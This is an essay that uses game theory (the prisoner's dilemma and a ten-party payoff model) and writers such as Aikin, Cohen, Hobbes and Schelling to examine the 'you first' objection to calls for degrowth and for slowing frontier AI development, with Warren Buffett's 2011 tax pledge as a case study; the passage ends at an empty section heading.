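# The "you first" objection to collective restraint: degrowth, the prisoner's dilemma and the pace of AI development

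## What collective restraint is and why going first costs more than it returns

People who call for a smaller economy or for slower development of artificial intelligence (AI) often get the reply "you first". The reply means that someone who thinks rich countries consume too much should begin by giving up their own car and flights, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should stop building it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced work. "You could just stop" was the most common theme among their critics, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports the employees' position that no single company or country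 can slow AI development alone.

Critics ask supporters of degrowth, a planned shrinking of production and consumption in rich countries, what they have done to lower their own standard of living. Alexander raises the same objection for countries in the subtitle of *Game Theory and Degrowth's Dilemma*: why embrace degrowth if other states and societies do not?

Degrowth and slower AI development are both forms of restraint, which means giving up something that benefits oneself, such as consumption, output or speed, because it harms or endangers everyone. Restraint is unilateral when one party holds back whatever the others do, and collective when all or most parties hold back under a rule or agreement that binds them. Advocates mostly ask for collective restraint, while "you first" is a demand for unilateral restraint, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how much the two differ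 in what they require people to give up and what they achieve.

The difference is plain in how advocates define degrowth. The term appeared in France in the early 2000s as *décroissance* and built on critical works of the 1970s, as Parrique recounts in *A response to the Financial Times*. He repeats his book's definition of degrowth as a "downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints planned democratically". Another advocate, writing in New Politics, described its aim as reducing total resource use, energy demand and emissions, mainly in rich, high-consuming nations, while improving people's well-being. The same writer dismissed as a straw man the idea that anyone wants simply to halve everybody's income.

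In *Degrowth movement is politically impractical*, Terzi (2024), a critic of the movement, instead describes degrowthers as hoping for a collective moral awakening, after which people would rapidly take up ascetic lives. If that is what degrowth means, "you first" is a natural response, since an advocate can become an ascetic tomorrow. But if degrowth means a democratic plan for a national economy, no household can carry it out alone. A household can live frugally, and many advocates may think it should, but doing so would not enact the policy they propose.

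Pacing, the corresponding proposal for AI, means deliberately slowing improvements in the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. This use of the term comes from the employees' statement and from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay separates a step Anthropic would take alone from others that need coordination across the industry and between governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a stop or a pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January.

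### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual explanation of why parties do not go first comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Inside Higher Ed printed, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. They can convict both on a minor charge, but they need a confession for the serious one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets seven years. If neither does, the serious charge fails.

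A suspect whose partner confesses gets seven years for confessing and ten for staying silent. If the partner stays silent, the suspect goes free by confessing and faces at least the minor charge by staying silent. Confessing is better in both cases, so both confess and serve seven years, although both would have done better if neither had confessed.

Game theorists describe staying silent as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the police) and confessing as defecting. They give the four possible results standard names:

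- The temptation payoff, T, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- The reward, R, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- The punishment, P, goes to each when both defect.
- The sucker's payoff, S, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player does better by defecting if the other cooperates, because T exceeds R, and also if the other defects, because P exceeds S. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. But because R exceeds P, two players who both defect end up worse off than two who both cooperate.

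Even if the suspects could meet before going to their separate cells and promise each other silence, each would then face the same four payoffs and the same reason to confess. A promise changes the outcome only if breaking it brings a penalty, or if the suspects care about keeping their word.

Economists use the same structure for climate policy. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, two countries each choose between restricting emissions and business as usual. With one set of payoffs, business as usual is dominant for both, and both end up with a bad outcome. With other payoffs, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country would restrict its emissions if it expected the other to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI, describing a situation in which everyone may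 be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. Anthropic had made both points in June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

### Ten parties instead of two

The world economy and AI development both involve more than two players, and some features of the problem appear only when there are more than two. Suppose there are ten parties, which could be countries deciding how much to produce or companies deciding how fast to improve their models. A party that practises restraint gives up 10 units, and its restraint benefits each of the ten parties, itself included, by 3 units. The units stand for whatever the parties care about, such as income, safety or a stable climate.

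Suppose there are ten parties, and each one that restrains itself loses 10 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 3. A party that restrains itself alone ends at −7. If all ten do so, each receives 30, loses 10 and ends at 20. If nobody does, everyone stays at 0. If nine do and one does not, that one receives 27 and loses nothing.

If k other parties restrain, a party that joins them ends with 3(k + 1) − 10, or 3k − 7, and a party that does not ends with 3k. Each party therefore gains 7 by not restraining, however many of the other nine restrain.

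| Parties that restrain | Result for each that restrains | Result for each that does not | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

The table includes all four payoffs of the two-party game: T is 27, R is 20, P is 0 and S is −7. In any row with both kinds of party, those that hold out get 10 more than those that restrain themselves. A party that stops restraining itself gains only 7, because it also loses the 3 units that its own restraint brought it.

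A party that goes first gives up 10 units to create 30 units of benefit, so the group as a whole gains 20. But 27 of the 30 units go to the other nine parties, and a purely self-interested party will count only its own 3, which leaves it worse off. Someone who counts everyone's gains equally will see a net improvement even in the row where a single party restrains, and will need some further reason not to go first.

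Collective restraint need not include everybody, as the middle rows show. Three parties that restrain together still lose 1 unit each. If a fourth joins, each of the four gains 2, while each of the six outside gains 12. An agreement among four is thus better for its members than no agreement, but each member would still prefer to be outside it.

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining yourself. The party with 27 units is free riding on nine others, but a party at 0 because nobody restrains is not, since there is no restraint to benefit from. "You first" can blur the two cases. A person who flies as often as ever while most neighbours have given up flying is taking advantage of them. If nearly everyone flies, a person who also flies but would vote to limit flying for all is exploiting very little sacrifice by others, though they may be open to other criticism.

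A party in the dilemma has two motives for not restraining itself. It fears that if it restrains itself and the others do not, it will end at −7 instead of 0. It is also tempted, because if the others restrain themselves, it can get 27 instead of 20 by not joining them. In a stag hunt, a related game, only the fear is present, so a credible assurance that the others will join is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, that assurance removes the fear but not the temptation. An outsider who watches a company refuse to slow down cannot easily tell which motive is at work. The AI Daily Brief similarly observed that when employees cite "competitive pressure", insiders mean a prisoner's dilemma, but most of the public will hear that the companies do not want to stop making money while everyone else is still making it.

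A binding rule can deal with both motives. Suppose the ten parties adopt a fine of 8 units for any party that does not restrain. Holding out then yields 3k − 8 and joining yields 3k − 7, so joining is better by 1 unit whatever the others do. All ten restrain, nobody pays the fine, and each ends with 20 units. Self-interest therefore gives every party a reason to vote for the rule and, until it passes, a reason not to restrain. A party that does both has consistent preferences, though whether it behaves well is a separate, moral question.

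Someone has to collect the fine. A government can do this for companies in its own territory, but it is harder across borders. As Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out, a slowdown in AI would need rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty that obliges them to.

The self-interested case for going first weakens further as the number of parties grows. If one party's restraint still produces 30 units of benefit in total, but ten thousand parties share it equally, each receives 0.003. Each party still ends at 20 if all restrain, but a party that restrains alone now ends at −9.997. A single consumer is in roughly this position with respect to the climate, whereas a large country or a leading AI company would keep a noticeable share of the benefit from going first.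 With b as the benefit to each party, c as the cost and N as the number of parties, the dilemma exists whenever b < c < Nb. Because b < c, a party loses by restraining whatever the others do, and because c < Nb, every party gains if all restrain.

The example assumes that all parties are the same size, that the cost of restraint stays at 10 however many others join, and that the parties choose only once. Real parties choose repeatedly. Duke Fuqua's *How game theory may indicate the future of international energy cooperation* (2026) treats national energy policy as a prisoner's dilemma in repeated rounds, where one country's choice becomes an incentive for the next. If going first led enough others to follow, the first party would recover its loss of 7. In the example, that would take at least three imitators.

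### Three questions inside one objection

People who say "you first" usually run together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

One question is whether joint restraint would be good. In the example, it leaves everyone at 20 rather than 0, but only because each party's restraint gives 3 units to each of the ten. If it gave half a unit, joint restraint would leave everyone at −5, so it would be a bad idea and there would be no dilemma. The real figures depend on facts about ecosystems, economies and AI systems. Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, lists five challenges that the economist Susskind had raised against degrowth: whether the concept is clear, whether growth can go on for ever on a finite planet, whether degrowth is a euphemism for recession, whether it lacks imagination, and whether it is politically possible. None of the five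 depends on how degrowthers live, so all five would remain even if every degrowther moved to a cabin without electricity.

Another question is whether a person, company or country must restrain itself alone. The relevant comparison is between −7 and 0 for that party, together with the 27 units that the others would gain. Someone can think joint restraint excellent and still deny a duty to take the loss alone. It is also possible to reject joint restraint but hold its supporters to it, as the AI researcher Jeremy Howard did in June 2026 in a thread that Willison (2026) copied to his weblog. Howard said that he did not want to slow AI's improvement of itself, but that a company which claims to want that slowdown, and which has the best model, should make sure that it cannot use the model for its own frontier research, while everyone else gets access. He argued that the frontier would then,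 by definition, not advance.

It does not quite follow that the leader's sacrifice could achieve the common goal without anyone else's. A rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, which would move the frontier. The frontier stays where it is only if the other companies also hold back. Howard's further point, that a leader who keeps the best tools to itself widens the gap in power, does not depend on the leader's sacrifice being enough.

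The remaining question is whether failing to go first discredits a call for joint restraint. This question is more about the speaker than the proposal. A speaker's conduct can bear on their sincerity, how strongly they believe in the danger, or their moral standing to criticise or make demands. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted Anthropic's sincerity, telling Scientific American that he did not think its June 2026 appeal was a genuine call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei believes what he writes, but inferred from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public that his concern comes second to commercial ambition: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

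The dilemma limits how much one can infer from such conduct. Neither an insincere supporter of joint restraint nor a sincere one who fears a payoff of −7 will go first, so a refusal does little to tell them apart. Postponing a share sale might also put Anthropic at a disadvantage against rivals that need capital as much as it does, so going ahead with the sale is weaker evidence than it seems. Karpf's argument that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic is better, because a company that asks for a rule binding everyone has no competitive excuse for proposing one that favours itself.

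Karpf's position also shows how separate the questions are. He distrusts the man who calls for slower development, but he thinks an unregulated race between AI companies would lead to the worst outcomes and wants the government to enforce limits on it. Howard thinks the proposal is wrong but wants its supporters to live by it anyway. The employees who signed the July statement want joint action and say no company can manage alone.

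Four general views answer the objection in different ways:

- Whoever calls for a sacrifice should make it first, because otherwise others have little reason to believe the speaker or to accept the demand.
- A party owes restraint only when others are bound too, because nobody has a duty to bear a loss that does little except enrich those who carry on as before.
- Each party should hold back even if the others do not, because their conduct does not excuse one's own share in a common harm.
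- Restraint would be a mistake even if everyone joined, because growth or faster AI development does more good than the harm it brings.

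## The view that those who call for sacrifice should make it first

Some people who say "you first" only want to end the conversation. Others mean one of at least five arguments, and an advocate who has answered one of them may still have to answer the rest:

- **Insincerity:** you do not believe what you say, or you would act on it.
- **Hidden cost:** your own conduct shows that the sacrifice is worse than you claim.
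- **Standing:** you are in no position to demand from others what you do not do yourself.
- **Burden-shifting:** you intend to let others carry the cost.
- **Assurance:** we might join you, but we need to see you move before we do.

### Rejecting a claim and trusting it less

Logicians call a reply that points to the speaker's own conduct a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Aikin (2008) sets out the textbook form in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*. Someone recommends a plan because of some fact but does not follow the plan, and a listener fallaciously concludes that the fact is false or the plan worthless. In one of Aikin's examples, a father who smokes tells his son not to, on the grounds that smoking is unhealthy and addictive, which is true whether or not the father smokes.

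But the son says only that his father has no right to lecture him, not that they are safe. Aikin reads such replies as challenges to the speaker's authority. People defer to an authority because they expect to hear what that person really thinks, so they have less reason to defer to someone who regularly acts as if their own claims were false. It is a mistake to reject a conclusion because of who states it, but it can be reasonable to give that person's testimony less weight.

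The more a case rests on the speaker's word, the more the speaker's conduct matters. Listeners can check the published temperature records that a campaigner cites, and the campaigner's flights have no bearing on those records. When an AI company warns about a model nobody outside has used, listeners have to take its word, so its conduct matters more. According to a Scientific American article on hypocrisy, the relevance of hypocrisy similarly depends on what the hypocrite is claiming.

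Aikin thinks that hypocrisy can also cast doubt on arguments, because an insincere speaker may have picked convenient evidence and left out the standard objections. A listener who does not know the field cannot easily tell, and so has good reason to look for a second opinion. Once someone competent has checked the argument, though, the speaker's habits are no longer evidence for or against it.

### Does the speaker believe it?

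For a charge of insincerity to hold, Aikin requires that the speaker's circumstances resemble those of the people being advised. A father who goes to bed later than his small child applies no double standard, because adults need less sleep. The conduct must also be a habit, so a vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs has been weak rather than insincere. Finally, the conduct must be recent, since people change their minds, as an atheist who used to be an altar boy presumably did.

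In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained why audiences care about a speaker's conduct. People learn most of what they know from others, and language lets a speaker pass on a belief he does not hold with almost no effort or risk. Anyone who believed everything they were told would be easy to exploit. Henrich proposed that learners therefore look for "credibility-enhancing displays", actions that would be against the speaker's interests if he did not hold the belief, such as eating a mushroom he has said is safe.

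Eating the mushroom is an unusually clear test of sincerity, because someone who believes his own praise of it loses nothing by eating it. If he refuses, he shows that he does not believe what he says. Restraint is a weaker test, since a believer who gives up flights or delays a product loses about as much as a sceptic would. Making that sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but failing to make it is much weaker evidence of insincerity.

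Going first can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than holding back is of insincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all advocates are sincere, and that going first is so hard that only 20% of sincere advocates and 2% of insincere ones do it. A listener who sees an advocate go first should raise the probability that the advocate is sincere from 50% to 91%, while a listener who sees an advocate hold back should lower it only to 45%. If going first were easy enough that 90% of sincere advocates and 20% of insincere ones did it, holding back would lower the probability to 11%.

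The charge of insincerity is therefore strongest when it concerns steps that require little sacrifice. A campaigner who flies where a train would take no longer, or a company that warns of danger but will not publish safety tests it has already run, has little excuse. The charge is much weaker against an AI company that does not close, or a degrowth advocate who keeps a job that requires a car.

### Is the sacrifice worse than advertised?

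Even when a speaker is sincere, their failure to follow their own advice can suggest that the advice is impracticable. Aikin takes this version of the objection from the conservative writer Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they did not work for the liberals who wrote them. In Aikin's reconstruction, people who recommend a plan and have the means to follow it normally do so, unless it is impracticable. If they do not follow it, it is probably impracticable, and people have no obligation to do what they cannot do.

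If advocates of degrowth claim that a life with much less consumption is more pleasant, and they could live that way tomorrow but do not, their conduct is evidence against the claim. This argument is weaker against advocates who say only that the sacrifice is necessary, because they do not claim that anyone would enjoy it.

The inference fails when restraint is harder for one person than for a group. Living without a car in a town built for cars is little evidence of what living without one would be like in a town with good trains. Aikin makes this point about Al Gore, whose critics called him a hypocrite for flying to warn about the climate. Aikin grants that Gore could have stopped flying, but argues that alternatives will stay scarce until enough people want them, and that until then individuals who act alone make excessive sacrifices. Aikin compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery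 who says that everyone should rush the robber. Together the passengers would overpower the robber, but anyone who rushed him alone would be shot, so the passenger is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat.

The comparison is a little too generous to Gore, because it excuses him from a heroic sacrifice but not from smaller ones. A passenger who rushes the robber alone loses his life and saves nobody, whereas Gore could have taken fewer flights without great hardship and emitted somewhat less.

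Aikin also describes a counter he calls "tu quoque judo". If even Gore, who is rich, motivated and under constant scrutiny, cannot avoid a large carbon footprint, then his failure supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little. In the same way, a father who cannot stop smoking is evidence that cigarettes are addictive. Advocates should not rely too heavily on this counter, because it supports only part of what they say. The father's habit is not evidence that smoking is unhealthy, and Gore's flights, though they may show how few alternatives people have, do not show how dangerous warming is.

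### Cohen's rich egalitarians

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether sincere advocates of a sacrifice do something wrong if they could make it themselves but don't. He put the question to people like himself, well-paid believers in equality who kept most of their money. He published his answer as an article, *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000), and the text of his lecture on it is included in the Gifford Lectures as *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*.

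Cohen remembered a radio phone-in from the 1970s with Harold Lever, a millionaire and senior Labour politician whose party was then nearly insolvent. A caller asked why Lever did not pay off the party's debts himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever did not answer, and the host treated the question as ridiculous. Cohen thought it deserved an answer, whatever that might be.

He accepted that rich egalitarians believe in equality, because people can knowingly do what they think is wrong, and can show their beliefs through regret or through criticism of others that hurts their own interests. He was puzzled by those who believed in equality, kept their money, and thought that keeping it was consistent with their principles. They needed a justification, whereas someone who says "I ought to give more, and I don't" admits a failing and may have an excuse for it.

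Cohen considered several ways rich egalitarians might justify keeping their money. One is that a single person's gift is too small to matter. He replied that getting twenty people out of dire straits is a small thing compared with the five million who remain there, but it is still important. He added that rich egalitarians nearly always give something, so they already act as if small sums were worth giving.

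The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered another justification, that expecting people to give voluntarily what they would gladly let the state take asks too much of their will. Cohen answered that a standing order at the bank removes the need to decide every month. He then described a device, which he owed partly to Martin Wilkinson, in which a voter receives a ballot paper and a standing-order form. The vote takes effect only if it is the casting vote for a party that will tax away a certain sum. The standing order takes effect only if that party loses, and it costs the voter the same sum. Someone willing to cast the vote cannot refuse to sign the order on the ground that signing is harder.

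Two other defences impressed Cohen more. The first is that people who give when their peers do not will fall behind them, and so will their children. The second is that some rich people can do more for equality by keeping their money, because it gives them access to decision-makers. Cohen found this second defence more credible in American politics than in British, which he judged somewhat more democratic. An AI company that says it must stay at the frontier to influence the rules relies on the same defence. It should be able to show something its influence has achieved, since otherwise anyone with money or a leading model could make the same claim.

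Cohen's Gifford lecture ends without a verdict, but *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), by Chris Freiman and a co-author, credits him with the conclusion that egalitarians must donate their excess income if the state is unlikely to redistribute it. It argues that the case for this is stronger than he realised. *If You're an Egalitarian…So What?* (Pleasants, 2025) considers the complaint that Cohen demands too much.

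Cohen's argument applies only imperfectly to restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. In Wilkinson's device, the voter loses the same sum whether the party wins or loses the election. In the example of the ten parties, a party that restrains itself ends at 20 if all the others do too and at −7 if none of them does. A country or company that will not go first therefore has a better excuse than a rich egalitarian who will not give first, because it is refusing a loss that joint restraint would not impose, while he is refusing one that he says he would accept as a tax.

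### Who may make the demand

An advocate with no such excuse may still be right about the policy but lack the standing to demand it of others. Cohen took up this idea in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which opens with an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance can justify the deliberate targeting of civilians. Cohen asked who was in a position to condemn such attacks, a separate question from whether they were wrong. He described two ways to challenge a critic's standing. One can reply that the critic has done something just as bad, or that he shares responsibility for the act he condemns.

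Philosophers have since tried to explain why hypocrites should lose this right. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* lists a series of articles on the question. In one of the best-known explanations, Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that hypocrites, by blaming others for faults they excuse in themselves, reject the equality between people that gives anyone a right to blame.

If that is correct, an advocate can often recover standing without making the whole sacrifice first. A frequent flyer who scolds the neighbours for flying is open to the objection, but one who says "we all fly too much, I do as well, and I would vote for a limit on all of us" is treating everyone alike. Calling for a rule is also not quite the same as blaming anyone. The objection is stronger against an advocate who shames people or expects voluntary sacrifices from them.

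An objection to someone's standing, even if it succeeds, applies only to that person. Someone without the same fault can make the same demand, and the listener will have to answer it. Arguments over standing can also go on for a long time. A later article, *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?*, challenges Cohen in the same way and concludes that he had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation.

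Not everyone who accuses an advocate of hypocrisy wants to defeat the cause. Gunster and colleagues found in *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?* (2018) that both supporters of climate action and conservative opponents make the charge. A supporter who calls a government hypocritical usually wants it to do more about the climate, while an opponent may hope that everyone will do less.

### Who will pay, and who will move

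The charge of burden-shifting is a suspicion that those who call for restraint will later leave the sacrifice to others, since a party that hopes to free ride has a reason to praise restraint. The suspicion is fair if the proposal exempts its author or burdens the author less than others, or if others have already begun to make sacrifices and the author has not.

Making the speaker go first is a poor remedy, however, because a company could delay one product now and still write a rule that severely harms its rivals later. A better test is what the proposer would lose under the proposal. Someone who asks for a rule that binds everyone, with penalties that would apply to them too, is not planning to free ride, even if they show no restraint until the rule takes effect.

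Of the five arguments, assurance is the least opposed to restraint. The person who makes it is open to joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Asking the advocate to move first makes sense if the step is easy to see, hard to reverse, and would change what the others do. Experiments and history are the way to find out whether people do follow those who go first.

But the advocate can also ask the critic to go first, and if both insist, neither will act. The advocate can test whether the critic means it by asking, "If I did, would you?" A critic who answers no was not looking for assurance, but may still have other objections, including the legitimate one that the sacrifice is a bad idea.

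### Warren Buffett's cheque

In August 2011 Warren Buffett, the head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, complained in The New York Times that America's leaders had asked for "shared sacrifice" but had spared him. His article, *Stop coddling the super-rich* (2011), called for higher taxes on people like himself. According to Wyoming Public Media (2011), his proposal would leave 99.7% of Americans alone, raise taxes on those who make more than $1 million, and raise them further on those who make more than $10 million.

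Buffett disclosed that he had paid $6,938,744 in federal income and payroll taxes for the previous year, as News & Review's *Buffett: Share the sacrifice* reported. That was 17.4% of his taxable income, a lower rate than any of the other 20 people in his office paid.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, replied in September. If Buffett was feeling guilty, he said, "I think he should send in a check". East Idaho News' *Warren Buffett to Match Republicans' Tax Donations* reported the remark and Buffett's answer, given in a January 2012 interview with Time magazine. Buffett said he would match any voluntary contribution to the Treasury by a Republican member of Congress, and would pay three dollars for every dollar from McConnell.

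*Buffett's first debt donation match* (Loomis, 2012) reports that Scott Rigell, a first-term congressman from Virginia, accepted Buffett's offer within days. (Loomis, a journalist at Fortune, disclosed that she was a friend of Buffett's and a Berkshire shareholder.) Rigell had decided in 2011, before the offer, to give 15% of his salary to the Treasury to pay down debt. Clerical errors kept his 2011 gift to about $23,000. For 2012 he planned to give about $26,000, which is roughly 15% of the congressional salary of $174,000. He asked Buffett to match both gifts, and Buffett agreed.

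Marketplace (2012) put the total pledged at $49,000. Buffett said he would wait until around 20 April to send the money, in case other members joined in, and Rigell was still only planning his second gift. The January reports therefore do not establish that Buffett paid.

Buffett's pledge was small for him, at about 0.7% of his federal tax bill for a single year. If a new law had raised his rate from 17.4% to, say, 30%, he would have owed about $5 million more every year, roughly a hundred times the pledge. But his offer had no stated limit, so it could have cost him far more. If all of the nearly 290 Republicans in Congress had given 15% of their salaries, he would have owed about $7.5 million.

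The pledge is therefore weak evidence that Buffett was sincere. A man with $39 billion could spend $49,000 on publicity without believing what he said. The open-ended offer is better evidence, though he could reasonably guess that few Republicans would accept it.

His failure to send a larger cheque is equally poor evidence of whether higher taxes would hurt the rich, since he could have afforded one. In 2006 Buffett had promised most of his fortune to charitable foundations, so he was willing to part with money but evidently preferred to give it to them rather than to the Treasury. A critic could fairly ask why the government should have a larger share of other people's money if Buffett did not choose to give it more of his own. Buffett could answer that a gift from one man is no substitute for a tax on 0.3% of the population. That may well be right, but it is an argument about taxation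 that he would still have to make.

None of this affected whether Buffett's factual claims were true. *Warren Buffett says the super-rich pay lower tax rates than others* (Holan, 2011), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated his comparison of the tax rates paid by the very rich and the middle class as true.

Buffett had fairly good standing to call for the tax, because he would have had to pay it too. The suspicion that he was shifting the burden to others has more merit than McConnell's remark suggests. Buffett's taxable income was only about 0.1% of his wealth. Even at a rate of 30%, he would have paid the government some $12 million a year out of $39 billion, while a surgeon or lawyer with an income just over the threshold and little wealth would have felt the change much more. A voluntary cheque from Buffett would not have corrected that imbalance, and a critic who objected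 to the imbalance should have asked for a tax on wealth.

McConnell does not seem to have wanted assurance. By 18 January his office had not responded to the three-for-one offer, according to Marketplace. He had never said that people like him should pay more, so he had no sacrifice of his own to make first and was not a hypocrite. Rigell had begun giving before Buffett offered anything, so the offer had not yet drawn a new gift from any member of Congress.

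## The view that restraint is owed only when others are bound too

Buffett wanted a law that would raise taxes on very rich people, including himself, but he did not pay the extra tax on his own. McConnell's remark implied that this was inconsistent. The example of the ten parties proves that it is consistent, and the view that a party owes restraint only when others are bound too is based on that proof.

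### Refusing alone and voting for the rule

If one of the ten parties cares only about its own result and expects the other nine to carry on as before, it will refuse to restrain itself now, because doing so would leave it at −7 instead of 0.

The party also has to vote on the rule with the fine of 8 units, which would raise its payoff from 0 to 20 units. Voting yes gains it 20 units if its vote is decisive and loses it nothing otherwise, so it votes yes.

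Two choices are inconsistent if no single ranking of the outcomes could lead to both. A party can consistently support the rule and decline to restrain alone, because it prefers restraint by all (20) to restraint by nobody (0), and restraint by nobody to restraining alone (−7). It cannot get from 0 to 20 by itself because it controls only one of the ten decisions, while the rule settles all of them.

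Now compare a second party that would get only half a unit, instead of 3, from each party's restraint.

| | Party that gains 3 from each restraint | Party that gains half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains alone | −7 | −9.5 |
| Nobody restrains | 0 | 0 |
| All ten restrain | 20 | −5 |
| Does it go first? | No | No |
| Does it vote for the rule? | Yes | No |

Both parties refuse to go first, so their refusal doesn't show which of them values joint restraint. To find that out, an observer has to look at how they vote.

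A party that goes first loses 7 units, while the other nine gain 27 between them, so a party that gave their gains more than about 26% of the weight it gives its own would go first. Critics can fairly call a party that refuses ungenerous, but they cannot infer from its refusal that it does not want the rule.

The proof assumes that going first doesn't lead others to follow. If a party expected enough others to follow, its refusal to go first would need another explanation. The proof also doesn't show good faith, because the party would prefer free riding on the other nine to a rule that binds all ten. It would gladly vote for a rule that exempted it, so a yes vote is good evidence of good faith only when the rule binds the voter.

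### From Hobbes to the hockey players

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people without a government, each with a right to do whatever might keep him alive. He argued in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* that people should be willing to give up this right if others are willing too, and be content with as much liberty as they would allow everyone else. A person who gives it up while others keep theirs only exposes himself "to prey". Hobbes thought promises do not help without a power to enforce them, because whoever keeps his promise first "does but betray himself to his enemy".

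Hobbes's first law of nature requires everyone to seek peace as far as they have hope of getting it, so people may not simply wait. Once a government can enforce agreements, the fear of being cheated is no longer reasonable, and whoever is due to act first must do so. Hobbes also held that people cannot escape a promise by citing a danger that did not stop them from making it. On this reasoning, a country that joins a treaty knowing that others may cheat could not leave merely because of that risk.

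His argument rests on the right to defend one's life, so it is strongest when the first to act risks ruin. A company that would go bankrupt by slowing down is closer to that case than one that would only earn less.

David Hume made a similar complaint in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. If he alone restrained himself while others did as they liked, he would be "the cully of my integrity", meaning its dupe. But in the section *Of the origin of government* he explained why some groups manage without a government. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not do this, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and even more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest.

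Hume added a motive that is missing from the ten-party example. People prefer a small advantage now to a larger one later, even when they know better. They choose the larger advantage when asked what they will do in a year, but give in as the moment approaches. Someone like that may want a rule partly as protection against his own weakness. He refuses to restrain himself today while sincerely hoping that the law will make him do it next year.

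The economist Amartya Sen later separated the two situations that Hume's neighbours and his thousand people illustrate, in a paper on how much a society should save for the future, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. His "assurance problem" is a stag hunt, in which a player who is sure that all the others will cooperate does best to cooperate too.

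The distinction affects what a party can reasonably ask for before it restrains itself. In an assurance problem, it can ask only for good reason to believe that the others will join, while in an isolation paradox it can ask for enforcement that also covers itself. A company that says it fears only being the one party to restrain itself is claiming to be in an assurance problem. It should then not object to a penalty for leaving, since it would never incur one.

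An isolation paradox does not determine how much restraint a rule should impose. Hammond notes that the best result may not require everyone to cooperate; for example, it is rarely worth having everyone vote. Economists used the paradox to argue that governments should discount the future benefits of public projects at less than the market rate of interest. But *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Warr and Wright, 1981) presents a model in which the market rate is the right one whether or not the paradox exists.

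The best-known name for this remedy is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) argued that social arrangements produce responsibility by coercing people in some way. He gave the example of bank robbery, which a society does not rely on robbers' sense of responsibility to prevent. The people whom the rule coerces agree to it because it coerces the others too.

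A year later, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a stick, Newsweek asked why hockey players still went without helmets. One player described the same preference. He said that it was foolish, and that he did it "because the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he added, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with these remarks. He also quoted Green's teammate Don Awrey, who had vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said. Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey did not wear one.

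According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players nearly always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots. These votes are better evidence than remarks to a reporter, because a player gains no credit from a secret vote.

Some players thought that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. But they also feared ridicule, and the star player Bobby Hull attributed the refusal to vanity. Schelling inferred that a rule can change how much a person loses by the act itself. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that his league requires. Giving up a car or a large house could work in the same way. If part of what people lose is status, giving these things up alone will be worse than doing so under a rule for everyone, and trying it alone is therefore a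 poor way to judge what the rule would be like.

Schelling also pointed out that a group's success in restraining its members is not always good for everybody else. The group may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or firms organising a monopoly. AI companies that agreed to slow down would also be competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Each company's preference for joint restraint shows only that it would be good for the companies, so anyone who claims it would benefit the public needs a separate argument.

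### A duty to work for an agreement

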